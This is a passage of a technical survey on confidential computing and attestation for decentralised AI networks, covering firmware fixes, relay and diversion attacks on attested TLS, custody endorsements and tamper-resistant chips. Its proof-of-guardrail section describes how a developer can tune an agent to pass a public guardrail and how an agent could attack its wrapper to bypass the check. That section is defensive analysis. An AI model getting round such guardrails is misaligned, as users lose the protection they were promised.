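2. The security processor includes its current number in every report. The signing key also depends on the number, so a processor running old firmware cannot sign as if it were running the new one.
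3. The relying party, or a service acting for it, rejects any report with a lower number, even if the signature and the measurement are correct.

For Fabricked, AMD's minimum version number is 5 for the EPYC 9005 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 29 for the 7003 series, which must also report a flag for the fix. This check should work even against an operator who uses Fabricked to forge the measurement, because the attack overwrites a value in main memory, while the version number comes from the security processor's own firmware.

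No such check is possible for TEE.fail, because a person who holds the stolen key can write any version number into a forged quote.

| Attack | What failed | Where the fix goes | How a relying party can spot an unfixed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | AMD's security processor did not check the routing lock | Security processor firmware | Version number in the report |
| BadAML | The guest's kernel ran the host's code without limits | The virtual machine's image | Measurement of the old image |
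| Old driver or kernel | The verifier accepted a version with known flaws | The list of approved versions | Measurement or GPU report, if it covers the file |
| Eclypsium's demonstration | A management or network processor could change the server's memory | The server's security settings | No sign in the model's replies; a quote can confirm that confidential mode is on |
| TEE.fail and DDRop | Memory encryption lacks freshness or repeats ciphertext | New processors | None, because the forged evidence looks valid |

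Some flaws can be mitigated without replacing the processor, even if a patch doesn't fully fix them. *StackWarp* (2026) mentions an earlier AMD flaw that AMD mitigated with a microcode update on Zen 3 and fixed on Zen 4. It leaves the guest's software to defend against attacks that infer secrets from visible ciphertext.

The version-number method depends on the chip maker publishing the right numbers. In May 2026, AMD (2026) published a bulletin listing fixes for two more routing-related flaws that ETH Zurich researchers had reported. On 24 September, it removed the minimum version numbers and flags from the bulletin without giving a reason. For the main server processors, the fixes came in the same firmware packages as the Fabricked fix, so a machine that meets the Fabricked minimum may well have them, but AMD does not say that meeting the minimum guarantees this.

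The timing of disclosure also favours operators. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025, and AMD published its bulletin on 14 April 2026, about four months after releasing the server fixes. In the meantime, customers did not know to demand a higher firmware version. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers need to install a fix before the public hears of it, even though confidential computing treats those providers as possible attackers. In a permissionless network, a dishonest operator could work out from the new firmware what it fixes and keep running the old version.

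Once the minimum version rises, the relying party has to ask for fresh evidence. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a machine that passed the day before could keep running vulnerable firmware. Targon rechecks machines every 72 minutes, which helps more here than it did against DDRop because the broker can apply the new minimum at the next check.

Stricter minimums also exclude honest operators. AMD sends its fixes to motherboard makers, who must turn them into updates for each product, and owners can do little if their maker is slow. When AMD published the Fabricked bulletin, it was still aiming to release the fix for the embedded version of the EPYC 9005 in April 2026, nearly five months after the fix for the server version. If a network enforces the new minimum immediately, it loses the machines still waiting for an update, but a grace period gives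 dishonest operators the same extra time.

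## Formal analysis of attestation protocols

Attestation can fail even on a server with sound hardware and current firmware, if the protocol between client and server has a flaw that a third party can exploit. Such flaws are hard to find by reading the protocol, because an attacker can open many connections at once and reuse a message from one in another. Researchers therefore use software to search for them.

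### How a symbolic tool searches for attacks

Tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin start from a simplified model of a protocol, in which messages are expressions instead of strings of bits. The model assumes that cryptography works perfectly, so nobody can open a ciphertext without the key or produce a signature without the private key. The attacker is the Dolev-Yao adversary, who has full control of the network.

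The researcher also states a property that should always hold. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, gives one for attestation. In simplified notation, for any quote q and connection keys x and y,

ClientAccepts(q, x) and ServerIssues(q, y) ⇒ x = y.

If a client accepts a quote that a server issued, the property requires that both happened on the same connection. The tool looks for any sequence of messages that breaks this property, across any number of simultaneous sessions. It may find an attack, prove that none exists in the model, or fail to reach an answer.

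A proof of this kind covers every sequence of messages, which testing can't do, but it applies only to the model. The model normally assumes that the chip's attestation key is secret, so a proof would not have revealed the TEE.fail attack. Researchers also choose what the model leaves out. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) uses Tamarin to prove secrecy and authenticity for its own attestation protocol, but it models one early key exchange as a secure channel and treats external dependencies as black boxes. The proof therefore doesn't rule out flaws in either.

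Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* added the start-up phase to a model of Intel TDX. With this larger model, the verification tool found violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy that earlier models, which covered only the attestation protocol, could not capture.

Even the assumption of perfect randomness can be wrong. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while signalling success, which might let an attacker guess a key that is unguessable in the formal model.

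### Joining a quote to an encrypted connection

A quote is of little use to a remote client unless the client knows its data will go to the machine that produced the quote. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, provides an encrypted connection. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the client and server each contribute a random value and derive shared keys from both. The server sends a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that a public key belongs to a named site. The server also signs the exchange with the matching private key.

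Attested TLS, which Lee and colleagues proposed for Atoma, adds a quote to this process. Designs differ in when the TEE signs the quote, and Sardar compares their weaknesses.

| When the TEE signs the quote | What has to change | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Certification arrangements and applications | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | TLS itself and applications | Diversion and relay |
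| After the handshake | Applications | None |

In a replay attack, the attacker presents an old quote. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this weakness in Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp inside TEEs. Before the review, the server's attestation report contained no timestamp or random value (nonce) from the client. An attacker who compromised one TEE once could therefore save its report and TLS keys and reuse them indefinitely. Including a nonce in the quote prevents replay, but not diversion or relay, which use fresh quotes.

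### Diversion to another machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS, which signs the quote before the handshake, and TLS-a, a proposed internet standard that signs it during the handshake. Both send the quote in place of the usual certificate, which makes the attack possible.

1. A client tries to connect to a particular company's server, which runs an approved program in a TEE.
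2. The attacker, who controls part of the network, redirects the connection to another machine running the same program in a TEE.
3. That machine generates a temporary key pair and obtains a fresh quote containing the client's nonce and the public key.
4. The client finds a genuine chip, the right measurement, the right nonce and a valid signature from the temporary key. It has no certificate to tell it whose machine this is.
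5. The client sends its data to the wrong machine.

An attacker needs control of the route and a second machine with the approved software to redirect a connection, and a compromised TEE on that machine to read the data. Because the attacker can choose the machine, Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break the security of all attested TLS connections. The warning applies to all connections only if clients accept the same software on any machine and check no other identity.

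*TEE Anchor* treats diversion as a threat only when it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with. It counters this with a custody endorsement showing which organisation the machine belongs to. But a hospital that must keep its records in one country would also object to diversion to an uncompromised machine abroad.

In a permissionless network, an attacker can register a compromised machine and wait for customers. Diversion also lets the attacker choose the victim, which weakens Lee and colleagues' argument that attackers cannot decide which user's request reaches which machine in Atoma's network. Tying a machine to an IP address, as Targon does, would not reliably protect against an attacker who controls the route.

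Checking an ordinary certificate as well as the quote narrows the gap, but the client then has to know that both belong to the same endpoint. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that moving a service into a confidential virtual machine does not determine where the client's TLS connection ends. For example, a company might keep its certificate's private key on a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming connections. A client could then verify the company's name and a genuine quote while the load balancer reads all the traffic. The paper proposes TLSLatch, which checks the service's identity separately and ties the attestation to the current connection, without changes to the application or its certificates.

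### Relaying a genuine quote

In a relay attack, the quote comes from the right machine, but the client's connection ends at the attacker. If the quote contains only a nonce, the attacker needs no stolen secret. The attacker answers the client's connection, forwards the nonce to a genuine machine, and passes the resulting quote back. The client accepts the quote and sends its data to the attacker.

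Including the server's public key in the quote prevents this simple version, because the attacker cannot sign with the matching private key. If that private key leaks, the attacker can sign the handshake and present a genuine, fresh quote for it. The key could leak through a software bug, a side channel or bad random numbers, or because someone supplied it to the program from outside.

An attacker can also impersonate an ordinary TLS server after its private key leaks. In this case, attestation adds almost none of the assurance it was meant to provide about the machine at the other end.

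Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list seven ways to bind a quote to a handshake. They modelled all seven in ProVerif, using a version of the protocol in which they had already fixed diversion, and found relay attacks on every one. The table also includes Meta's earlier method, taken from Sardar's April 2026 account.

| Value in the quote | Systems or proposals using it |
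|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, as of April 2026 |
| Client's attestation nonce | None named |
| Early exporter | None named |
| Server's public key | None named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, an implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification |
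| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 06 of a proposed internet standard |

TLS derives the early exporter value from the client's opening message, before the server has contributed anything. None of the seven includes a secret that only this client and this server share.

A quote could include such a secret, but a quote sent during the handshake cannot include the keys that encrypt the client's data. TLS derives those keys from the whole exchange up to the server's last handshake message, and the quote is part of that exchange. Sardar concludes that a quote sent at this stage can be bound at most to the keys that protect the handshake.

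A quote signed after a connection is set up can cover that connection. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine machine, with different keys, so a quote made for one does not match the other. The server can also attest again later on the same connection, which suits a network such as Targon that rechecks its machines. Attesting after setup requires an additional exchange of messages. The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, and a stolen attestation key would still defeat the design.

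Sardar's view shifted as he modelled more of the problem. In 2024, he recommended attestation during the handshake for its speed and its security "via formal verification".

#### How likely the key is to leak

According to TEE Anchor, the leak that enables a relay attack requires physical access under its assumptions. Sardar and colleagues argue that relay attacks work without physical access, and their examples of bugs and poor random numbers support this in principle. The dispute matters less when the attacker is an anonymous operator, who has physical access and also controls the network around the machine. An operator who extracted a server's TLS key, as the TEE.fail team extracted OpenSSL's signing keys, could answer clients from an unprotected computer while the protected one supplied fresh quotes.

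The basic exchange for releasing a model's weights has the same weakness, because it too assumes that the private key never leaves the TEE.

### Vendors' replies and the SEAT group

The researchers reported the relay attacks to a vendor on 7 October 2025 and received an acknowledgement on 14 December. Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines, published an advisory on 23 March 2026, and the CVE entry followed three days later.

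SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* links CVE-2026-33697 to Private Processing and Contrast, but the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* names only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware. Contrast has a separate advisory for relay attacks, published on 29 July and rated 7.4 out of 10 for severity.

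Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the findings. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists no complete workaround, only partial measures, including current firmware, stricter checks on the quote, and certificates for both client and server.

Privasys, another company affected, archived its handshake attestation code for two programming languages on 4 September and moved to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its implementation in July. Sardar and colleagues list no acknowledgement from Meta in their September timeline and consider both Private Processing and Contrast still vulnerable.

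Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the research but objects to headlines claiming that confidential computing is broken. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and has an interest in that view, but it is right that the researchers broke a way of combining two protocols, not the chips or the signatures on the quotes.

The severity scores also need to be compared with care. Sardar and colleagues take the CVE's score of 7.5, against 5.9 for Fabricked, as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. But the 7.5 rating assumes local access and a complex attack, while WireTap and TEE.fail have no score because the chip makers exclude physical attacks. The draft's 14 published advisories also cover fewer than 14 separate flaws, since three describe the same fault in Cocos AI. Another concerns Contrast policies that fail to detect substituted software images,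 which does not look like a handshake problem.

A protocol model can miss implementation errors, as one of the Cocos AI advisories shows. The software could accept an AMD quote even when the field meant to bind the quote to the connection was empty. A model that assumes the client checks this field would not reveal that the code skips the check.

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is developing a standard. According to Sardar, it is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing without formal methods and missed the relay attacks, which is a good argument for requiring formal analysis.

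The earlier proposal was withdrawn on 23 July 2026. Its successor keeps attestation during the handshake and adds an optional round afterwards, while a rival draft attests only after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues argue that attesting after the handshake makes attesting during it unnecessary. Sardar co-wrote the rival draft, so he has a stake in the choice, but others can check the attacks by running the public ProVerif models.

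### Removing the single verifier

The protocols above assume that the client, or one service acting for it, verifies the quote. Ideally, a decentralised network would not depend on a single verifier. Atoma's design records attested public keys on a blockchain. Targon has many validators, though all of them rely on the same broker.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes a more ambitious separation of powers for networks of AI agents. Smart contracts set the rules for a task, attested TEEs carry it out, and separate adjudicators check the output before its release. A blockchain keeps the record, and a body run by token holders hears disputes. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, which is developing the system and its token. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its main example, a cross-border payment, is a design study. Ruan argues for the separation of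 powers but does not formally prove that the attestation protocol is secure.

Using several verifiers reduces the risk from a dishonest verifier. If each of five independent verifiers has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 0.1%. However, all five would accept a forged quote.

After the verifiers jointly record that a machine passed, the client still needs to know that its connection ends at that machine. If the machine's public key is published on a blockchain, an attacker with the leaked private key could read requests encrypted with the public key until the network revoked it. A useful proof would therefore have to model the verifiers' vote, the revocation and the client's connection together.

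### From a guardrail that ran to an agent that is safe

Even a perfect attestation protocol only links a result to the program that produced it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much that link helps someone using another developer's AI agent. A guardrail is a check that blocks or flags an agent's unsafe actions or replies. A developer can advertise a guardrail without running it, and users cannot inspect the agent because its instructions are private.

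Their system puts the open-source guardrail g inside a wrapper program f, which runs in a TEE and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent.

1. The TEE measures f, including the guardrail and its settings. The developer then loads the private agent A, which the measurement does not cover.
2. The user sends a request x. The program f runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a reply r.
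3. The TEE signs a document containing the measurement of f and the value d = Hash(x, r).
4. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code and checks it, the signature and d.

If all the checks pass, the user knows that the published wrapper processed this request and returned this reply, and the developer has not had to reveal the agent. The design permits the developer to leave x out of the hash, but then the user no longer knows which request the reply answered.

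Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They simulated changes to the guardrail's code, the signed document and the reply, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. These tests confirm that the implementation compares the hashes and signatures correctly, but they do not test the enclave's isolation. The design also relies on Amazon to measure the code and protect the signing keys.

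The agent and the content-safety guardrail both called language models that external services ran outside the enclave. The proof therefore shows which service the code was written to call, but users have to trust the service's answers.

| Step | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety check | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 30% |
| Reply in the content-safety test | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 38% |
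| Fact check | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 28% |
| Reply in the fact-checking test | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, which matches the mean of the two content-safety rows. All four rows average 30%. Individual times varied widely, so neither average is precise. Signing the document took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The enclave has to keep the whole guardrail environment in memory, so the server cost $0.192 an hour, versus $0.0104 for a small ordinary one.

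A malicious developer can satisfy the proof without breaking anything. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can test misleading replies on a private copy until some pass, then instruct the agent to produce similar ones. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users and still presents a valid proof. Hiding the guardrail would prevent this testing, but users could no longer check the proof because they need the code to verify the measurement.

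Even when the developer is honest, a guardrail with a valid proof can miss much of what it should stop. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the content-safety guardrail caught 54% of unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. The fact checker caught 81% of false claims.

If f lets the agent run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, the agent could also attack the wrapper from within and bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's private part to prompts that cannot execute code. They also want users to demand proofs for guardrails that the research community has tested and recommended, since most users cannot judge a guardrail from its code.

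## Deployed networks: who may join and who vouches for the machines

Until autumn 2025, anyone with a suitable Intel processor and a valid attestation quote could join the Secret Network blockchain. After WireTap and TEE.fail showed how an attacker can forge quotes, networks that had relied on quotes alone needed other evidence about a machine before admitting it.

### What the networks did

In its WireTap statement, Secret Network reports that the researchers attacked only its test network and gave assurances that they had taken nothing confidential from the live one. Before the attack became public, the project's upgrade 1.22 stopped admitting new machines and set up a list of trusted ones. It also replaced the secret seed that unlocks the contracts' data in case somebody else had already extracted it, though the project had no evidence that anyone had. The new seed protects only later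 data, so anyone who had copied the old one could still read whatever it had encrypted.

According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, Secret Network had frozen registration once before, in October 2022, after two Intel flaws disclosed that August put the same seed at risk. The paper adds that nobody can be certain whether someone had already tried the attack.

Under Secret Network's current rules, set out in its *Semi-Permissioned Model*, machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud can join freely. Any other machine must be on a whitelist built into the network's enclave program or win approval in a governance vote. The whitelist identifies each machine by a number derived from its Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which is unique to each Intel platform.

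This check works against forged quotes because the PPID is in the certificate that Intel issues for the machine. An attacker who steals a signing key from a server at home can sign a quote with any measurement, but cannot change the PPID in Intel's certificate. However, resetting SGX, replacing the motherboard or installing some firmware updates changes a machine's PPID, so an honest operator who installs a security fix may have to apply to the list again.

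According to Secret Network's statement, the WireTap team also attacked Phala, Crust Network and IntegriTee. TEE.fail later targeted Phala's dstack toolkit, among other systems. On the day that attack became public, Phala (2025) told customers they needed to do nothing, and it announced no new admission rule. It said that its servers were in professionally managed data centres with biometric access and video surveillance, and that workloads ran only on whitelisted processors.

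Phala also claimed there was "no feasible path" for the attack, but a technician with access to the servers would have one. It said anyone could check the location and certification of every machine. However, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the hardware registry meant to support these checks still had no publicly searchable interface in mid-2026.

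Flashbots, the research organisation that develops BuilderNet, made no changes to it. Flashbots pointed out that the TEE.fail team had attacked a laboratory copy. On the live system, operators need approval, must use approved cloud providers and must connect from listed IP addresses. Flashbots acknowledged that the researchers had also described forging Azure's attestation evidence, but said an attacker would still fail the address check.

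Secret Network admits any Azure machine. This rule is sound if the software checks Microsoft's own signature on the evidence. If the software instead relies on Intel's quote to authenticate the Azure part of the evidence, a forged quote could defeat the rule.

Automata supplies smart contracts that verify Intel quotes on a blockchain. The TEE.fail team got Automata's verifier to accept a forged quote on a test network. According to the Ritual employee's post, Automata's contracts are on 11 live blockchains, and ElizaOS, Espresso and Puffer's UniFi are among the projects that lose their guarantees if quotes can be forged. Some users of the verifier add their own controls, such as lists of approved measurements, address restrictions or deposits. Address restrictions help more than the other two, because a forger can copy an approved measurement and a deposit does not deter copying that goes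 undetected.

| Network | What the researchers attacked | Who could join after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Network | Its test network (WireTap) | Azure machines freely; others by whitelist or vote |
| Phala | Phala Network (WireTap) and applications built with dstack (TEE.fail) | Whitelisted processors in data centres; no new rule announced |
| BuilderNet | A laboratory copy (TEE.fail) | Approved operators, clouds and IP addresses, as before |
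| Users of Automata's verifier | The verifier on a test network (TEE.fail) | Varies by project |

### Did every network restrict entry?

The Ritual employee describes the response this way: "Everyone moved to permissioned. Or was already there." The post also makes a more careful claim, that every network that published a response either already had controls on operators beyond attestation or added them afterwards. The statements from Secret Network, Phala and BuilderNet support this second claim. Secret Network fits it least well, because anyone who rents a machine from Azure can still join without asking permission.

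The short version goes too far because it counts only networks that responded. For ElizaOS, Espresso and Puffer, the post reports exposure to the attack but no response. Months after the attacks, Targon's 2026 design still let anyone with the right hardware register, and it had no custody check. The post itself mentions Marlin Oyster, which describes open entry for operators who use Amazon's Nitro. So the record shows that networks holding shared secrets closed entry or already restricted it, but there is little evidence about the rest.

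Networks that mostly buy results have less reason to ask who owns a machine. Bittensor, a case study in the survey by Lui and colleagues, consists of many subnets, including Targon, that each pay for a different service. In a typical subnet, operators called miners do the work and validators score it. The blockchain combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with larger deposits, and pays the miners accordingly. Holders of most of the deposits could steer the payments by agreeing on false scores. Validators can also mark down a miner for poor answers, but scoring cannot detect whether the miner copied a prompt. A subnet that handles private data therefore needs another safeguard, which is why Targon added TDX.

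### Naming the owner of a machine

Networks that do need confidentiality want a custody endorsement from someone other than the operator. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that chip vendors, by excluding physical attacks, implicitly assume the machine is in a trustworthy data centre, and that customers should be able to verify this. Both authors have ties to Flashbots, which is working on such a system.

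Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (PoE). It uses a machine's Platform Instance Identity (PIID), an identifier that is related to the PPID and changes when the owner resets the platform. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, sets out the format.

1. The owner, or a service acting for the owner, extracts the PIID from the machine's certificate, its registration data or one of its quotes.
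2. The issuer signs a statement containing the PIID, the owner's name (preferably a web domain) and the dates between which the statement is valid.
3. The relying party's verifier receives the statement along with the quote. It checks the signature and the dates, and compares the two PIIDs in full.
4. If they match, the verifier reports the owner's name, and the relying party decides whether that owner is acceptable.

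A forged quote from an attacker's own server would contain a PIID for which no trusted company has signed.

An endorsement identifies an owner but contains nothing about guards, locks or cameras, so the customer has to infer physical protection from the owner's reputation. It is also only as trustworthy as its signer. Bronk and colleagues let each relying party choose which signers to accept, so someone still has to keep a list, but of companies instead of machines.

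Revocation is the weakest part of the design. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If a company sold a server after two years without resetting it, the endorsement would still name the old owner for another three years.

A reset gives the machine a new PIID, and the Ritual post argues that quotes forged under the old identity will then fail verification against current endorsements. This works only if the verifier has the current endorsements. A thief who saved both the stolen key and the old endorsement might be able to keep using them until the endorsement expires or Intel revokes the key's certificate. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, which reduce this risk.

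The tools are now available, although the post still described them as unreleased in mid-2026. According to Benny_Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a moderator's notice on Intel's forum, the first release only extracted identities. The July draft describes open-source programs that sign endorsements and check them against quotes. Intel also plans to put the endorsement inside the quote itself. Until then, operators have to distribute it separately, and according to the post they will wait rather than build a system they would soon discard. As of mid-2026, there was no known equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP, according to the post.

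### The Proof of Cloud alliance

A PoE needs an owner who is willing to sign, and the Proof of Cloud alliance tries to cover machines whose hosting company can't or won't sign. Secret Network announced the alliance with Phala, Near, Oasis and Nillion in October 2025, as a group of operators who inspect each other's machines and confirm that the servers are in real data centres. The alliance plans three levels of evidence.

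| Level | Evidence | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People visit and confirm that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control | In use |
| 2 | Cryptographic link between the TEE's quote and a TPM on the cloud host | Specified, not deployed |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | Specified, not deployed |

Members held their first inspection ceremony at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference, according to zkVerify (2025). The Ritual employee had urged Automata to join, and iExec's *Proof of Cloud* now lists Automata as a member, along with Flashbots, Aleph Cloud and others. In mid-2026 the alliance's website could check a submitted quote, but smart contracts could not look up the result.

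Human inspection does not scale to thousands of machines, because somebody has to visit every processor. A visit also shows only where the server was that day, and the owner could move it the following week. Level 3 is meant to close this gap. The inspectors also come from companies that sell services on the inspected hardware, so they have an interest in approving one another. Requiring several members to confirm each machine would help if they don't all depend on the same customers or investors.

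Level 2 follows *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which describes a prototype for Google's cloud and Intel TDX. The prototype is meant to stop an attacker from replaying evidence or relaying it from another machine. According to the Ritual post, the scheme works even if the hypervisor is malicious. Cryptography reduces the trust placed in the cloud provider but does not remove it. The design does not trust the provider with the data inside the virtual machine, but it does rely on the provider to issue certificates honestly, and a false certificate could defeat the scheme.

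### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google vouch for

The large cloud providers already give customers some information about custody, in different ways. The table lists what it costs a smart contract to check the evidence, measured in gas, the unit in which Ethereum prices computation. The details come from the Ritual post, except those about Google's host registry.

| Service | What the company vouches for | What the customer cannot check | Checking by smart contract |
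|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nitro | The software measurement and Amazon's custody, in one signed document | What Amazon's own staff and hypervisor do | Direct, about 63 million gas |
| Microsoft's Azure, with TDX or SEV-SNP | That the virtual machine's TPM belongs to Azure | Whether Microsoft's management layer matches its published source code | Indirect only |
| Google Cloud, with TDX | That the host is Google's, and that the firmware is the version Google released | The source code of that firmware | Intel's quote directly, about 4–5 million gas; not the host record |

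Nitro is the simplest to verify because one signature covers everything, but it offers the least protection from the operator. It isolates programs through Amazon's hypervisor and does not encrypt their memory, so the hardware does not stop an Amazon employee with physical access from reading it. Azure encrypts memory, but its TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, and the customer's own start-up measurements reach the verifier through that layer. Microsoft has published the source code, but nobody outside Microsoft can confirm that the running program was built from it.

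The post reported that Google provided no custody statement for TDX machines, so anyone could start Google's published firmware at home and produce a quote that looked just like one from a Google data centre. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* now describes two checks that address this. The verifier first looks up the PPID from the quote's certificate in a public registry, which gives the host's region and the date when Google last set up its attestation certificates. The verifier then checks a field in the quote that contains a hash of the customer's project number, the region and the virtual machine's ID.

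The registry lookup, rather than the hash, stops a quote forged at home, because an attacker who can forge a quote can also fill in the hash. The hash helps against the diversion attacks that Sardar and colleagues describe, because a client who knows which virtual machine to expect can reject a genuine quote from another one.

Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its verification software. It calls the check a Google-specific solution and would prefer Intel's PoE, which any hosting company could adopt. The lookup is a web request, which a smart contract cannot make, so a trusted party would have to report the result to the blockchain. On Google's cloud, Phala's dstack already combines the TDX quote with evidence from a Google-managed TPM, according to Phala's documentation.

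According to the Ritual employee, Google can still get into its own customers' machines. Google signs the firmware but not the ACPI tables that the host supplies at start-up, which BadAML also exploits. The customer knows whose building the machine is in, but has to trust that company not to use the tables to get in.

Smaller hosting companies such as OVH and OpenMetal rent out whole TDX servers without a proprietary layer in between. In mid-2026 neither offered an endorsement. PoE would make the most difference for these companies, because their signatures would then count in the same way as Google's.

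### Back to the large cloud companies

The commenter who asked whether the Ritual post's advice came down to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon also thought the post contradicted itself. Its first half warns against relying on TEEs to protect very valuable secrets, particularly from governments, and its second half recommends a few cloud providers that answer to those governments.

The author replied that the first half claims only that current TEEs fail when an attacker has the physical machine. A cloud company's endorsement addresses this because the machine is in the company's building. The author conceded that this concentrates the network in a few companies. The author presented PoE and Proof of Cloud as ways to spread the job of endorsing more widely, but conceded that neither removes the threat from governments.

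The reply is right about physical attacks, but it leaves a network presented as decentralised dependent on the companies it was meant to avoid, at least until smaller hosts start signing endorsements. Placing the machines in three companies' data centres sacrifices little if the goal is cheaper computing or protection against one operator's mistakes, but it defeats most of the purpose if the network is meant to withstand pressure on those companies.

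Another commenter questioned whether gatekeeping always harms decentralisation, since open entry lets in Sybil attackers and a group that votes on newcomers might end up more diverse than an open one. The author accepted that members could endorse one another, and compared the Internet Computer, a blockchain whose participants vote on who may provide machines, with level 1 of Proof of Cloud. Secret Network's governance votes work similarly, though voters who never see the server can only judge the applicant.

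### Orders from governments

A cloud company with perfect physical security can still receive a legal order. The Ritual employee gives national security letters as the main example and counts more than 11,000 of them in 2023. US law restricts these letters to certain records, such as subscriber and billing details, so an order to hand over keys or tap live data would need another legal power. Legal orders are still a risk because governments have such powers too and can often impose secrecy.

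A company under such an order controls the hypervisor, the network and the supply of firmware updates. Memory encryption should still keep it from reading a running program's data directly, but it could record whatever enters or leaves the TEE, or install altered firmware. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware transparency before moving to Apple, argues in a passage quoted in the post that confidential computing serves to make compelled disclosure too expensive. In her view, a cloud company would be foolish to order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business. The post adds that this reasoning holds within one company and one legal system but may fail for a machine in another country.

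The post also raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that a government could order Intel or AMD to disclose the keys of a particular machine. Both companies probably keep the root keys of the chips they ship. If the cloud company also cooperated, the government would have both the encrypted data and the means to decrypt it. The post gives no example of such an order, so this is an inference about what the design permits. Custody endorsements would offer little protection, because the chip maker also issues the certificate that contains the machine's identity, and could presumably copy an endorsed machine's identity into a false certificate.

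Spreading machines across countries does not help if each one holds the full data, because a government then needs to compel just one operator.

### Hardware that resists its owner

Endorsement schemes require each server's holder to be trustworthy, because whoever holds a server can compromise it. The alternative is to build hardware that its holder cannot compromise.

How much tamper resistance the hardware needs depends on what its holder has to lose. A cloud company under contract would lose customers if an inspector found an opened server, so tamper-evident seals and regular inspections may be enough. An operator who wants to cheat secretly and stay in the network is harder to deal with, because the chip itself must detect and report the tampering. An anonymous operator willing to sacrifice the machine has no reason to fear a report, so the hardware must destroy or withhold its keys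 before the operator can reach them.

In November 2026, AMD announced the Versal TR chips, which have some of these features. AMD bonds a second die full of sensors to the back of the main one, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The sensors detect physical attacks, and the chip won't start if someone has tampered with the extra die or removed it. The back needs protection because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, as TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains. An attacker who thins the chip from behind can watch its transistors switch, or disturb them with a laser. Researchers have used optical probing to recover partial configuration data from older AMD parts.

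The chips are for defence systems, network equipment and industrial machines, so they could suit some of the edge devices that Kiri and colleagues considered, though probably not the cheapest. They would not protect a rented server running a large language model. AMD has not changed the threat model of its EPYC server processors, and in September 2026 it again declined to release a fix for a physical attack on them. The announcement also describes protection for the chip itself, whereas WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop all attacked the connection between the chip and its external memory.

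AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof, and that the protection applies only to specified attacks. It expects samples in the second half of 2027 and full production in the first half of 2028, so independent laboratories cannot test the claims before then. Cost has held back earlier designs of this kind. TechRadar cites researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who judged in 2024 that defences that detect attacks from the back work very well but are expensive and need much customisation.

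Open-hardware projects are also trying to remove the need to trust the chip maker. Flashbots started the Trustless TEE Initiative, which supports several lines of research. One is a signing chip that stores no key and instead regenerates it each time from tiny manufacturing variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Another is open-design chips that people can inspect without damaging them, since a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. The initiative also hopes to build a complete new TEE.

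The Ritual employee expects the signing chip to take four years and notes that the complete TEE still needs a feasibility study. Flashbots also follows FlexHEG, a project on physically secure hardware for AI in the cloud, and spaceTEE, which would put the computer in a satellite, where few attackers can reach it.

### The end of SGX

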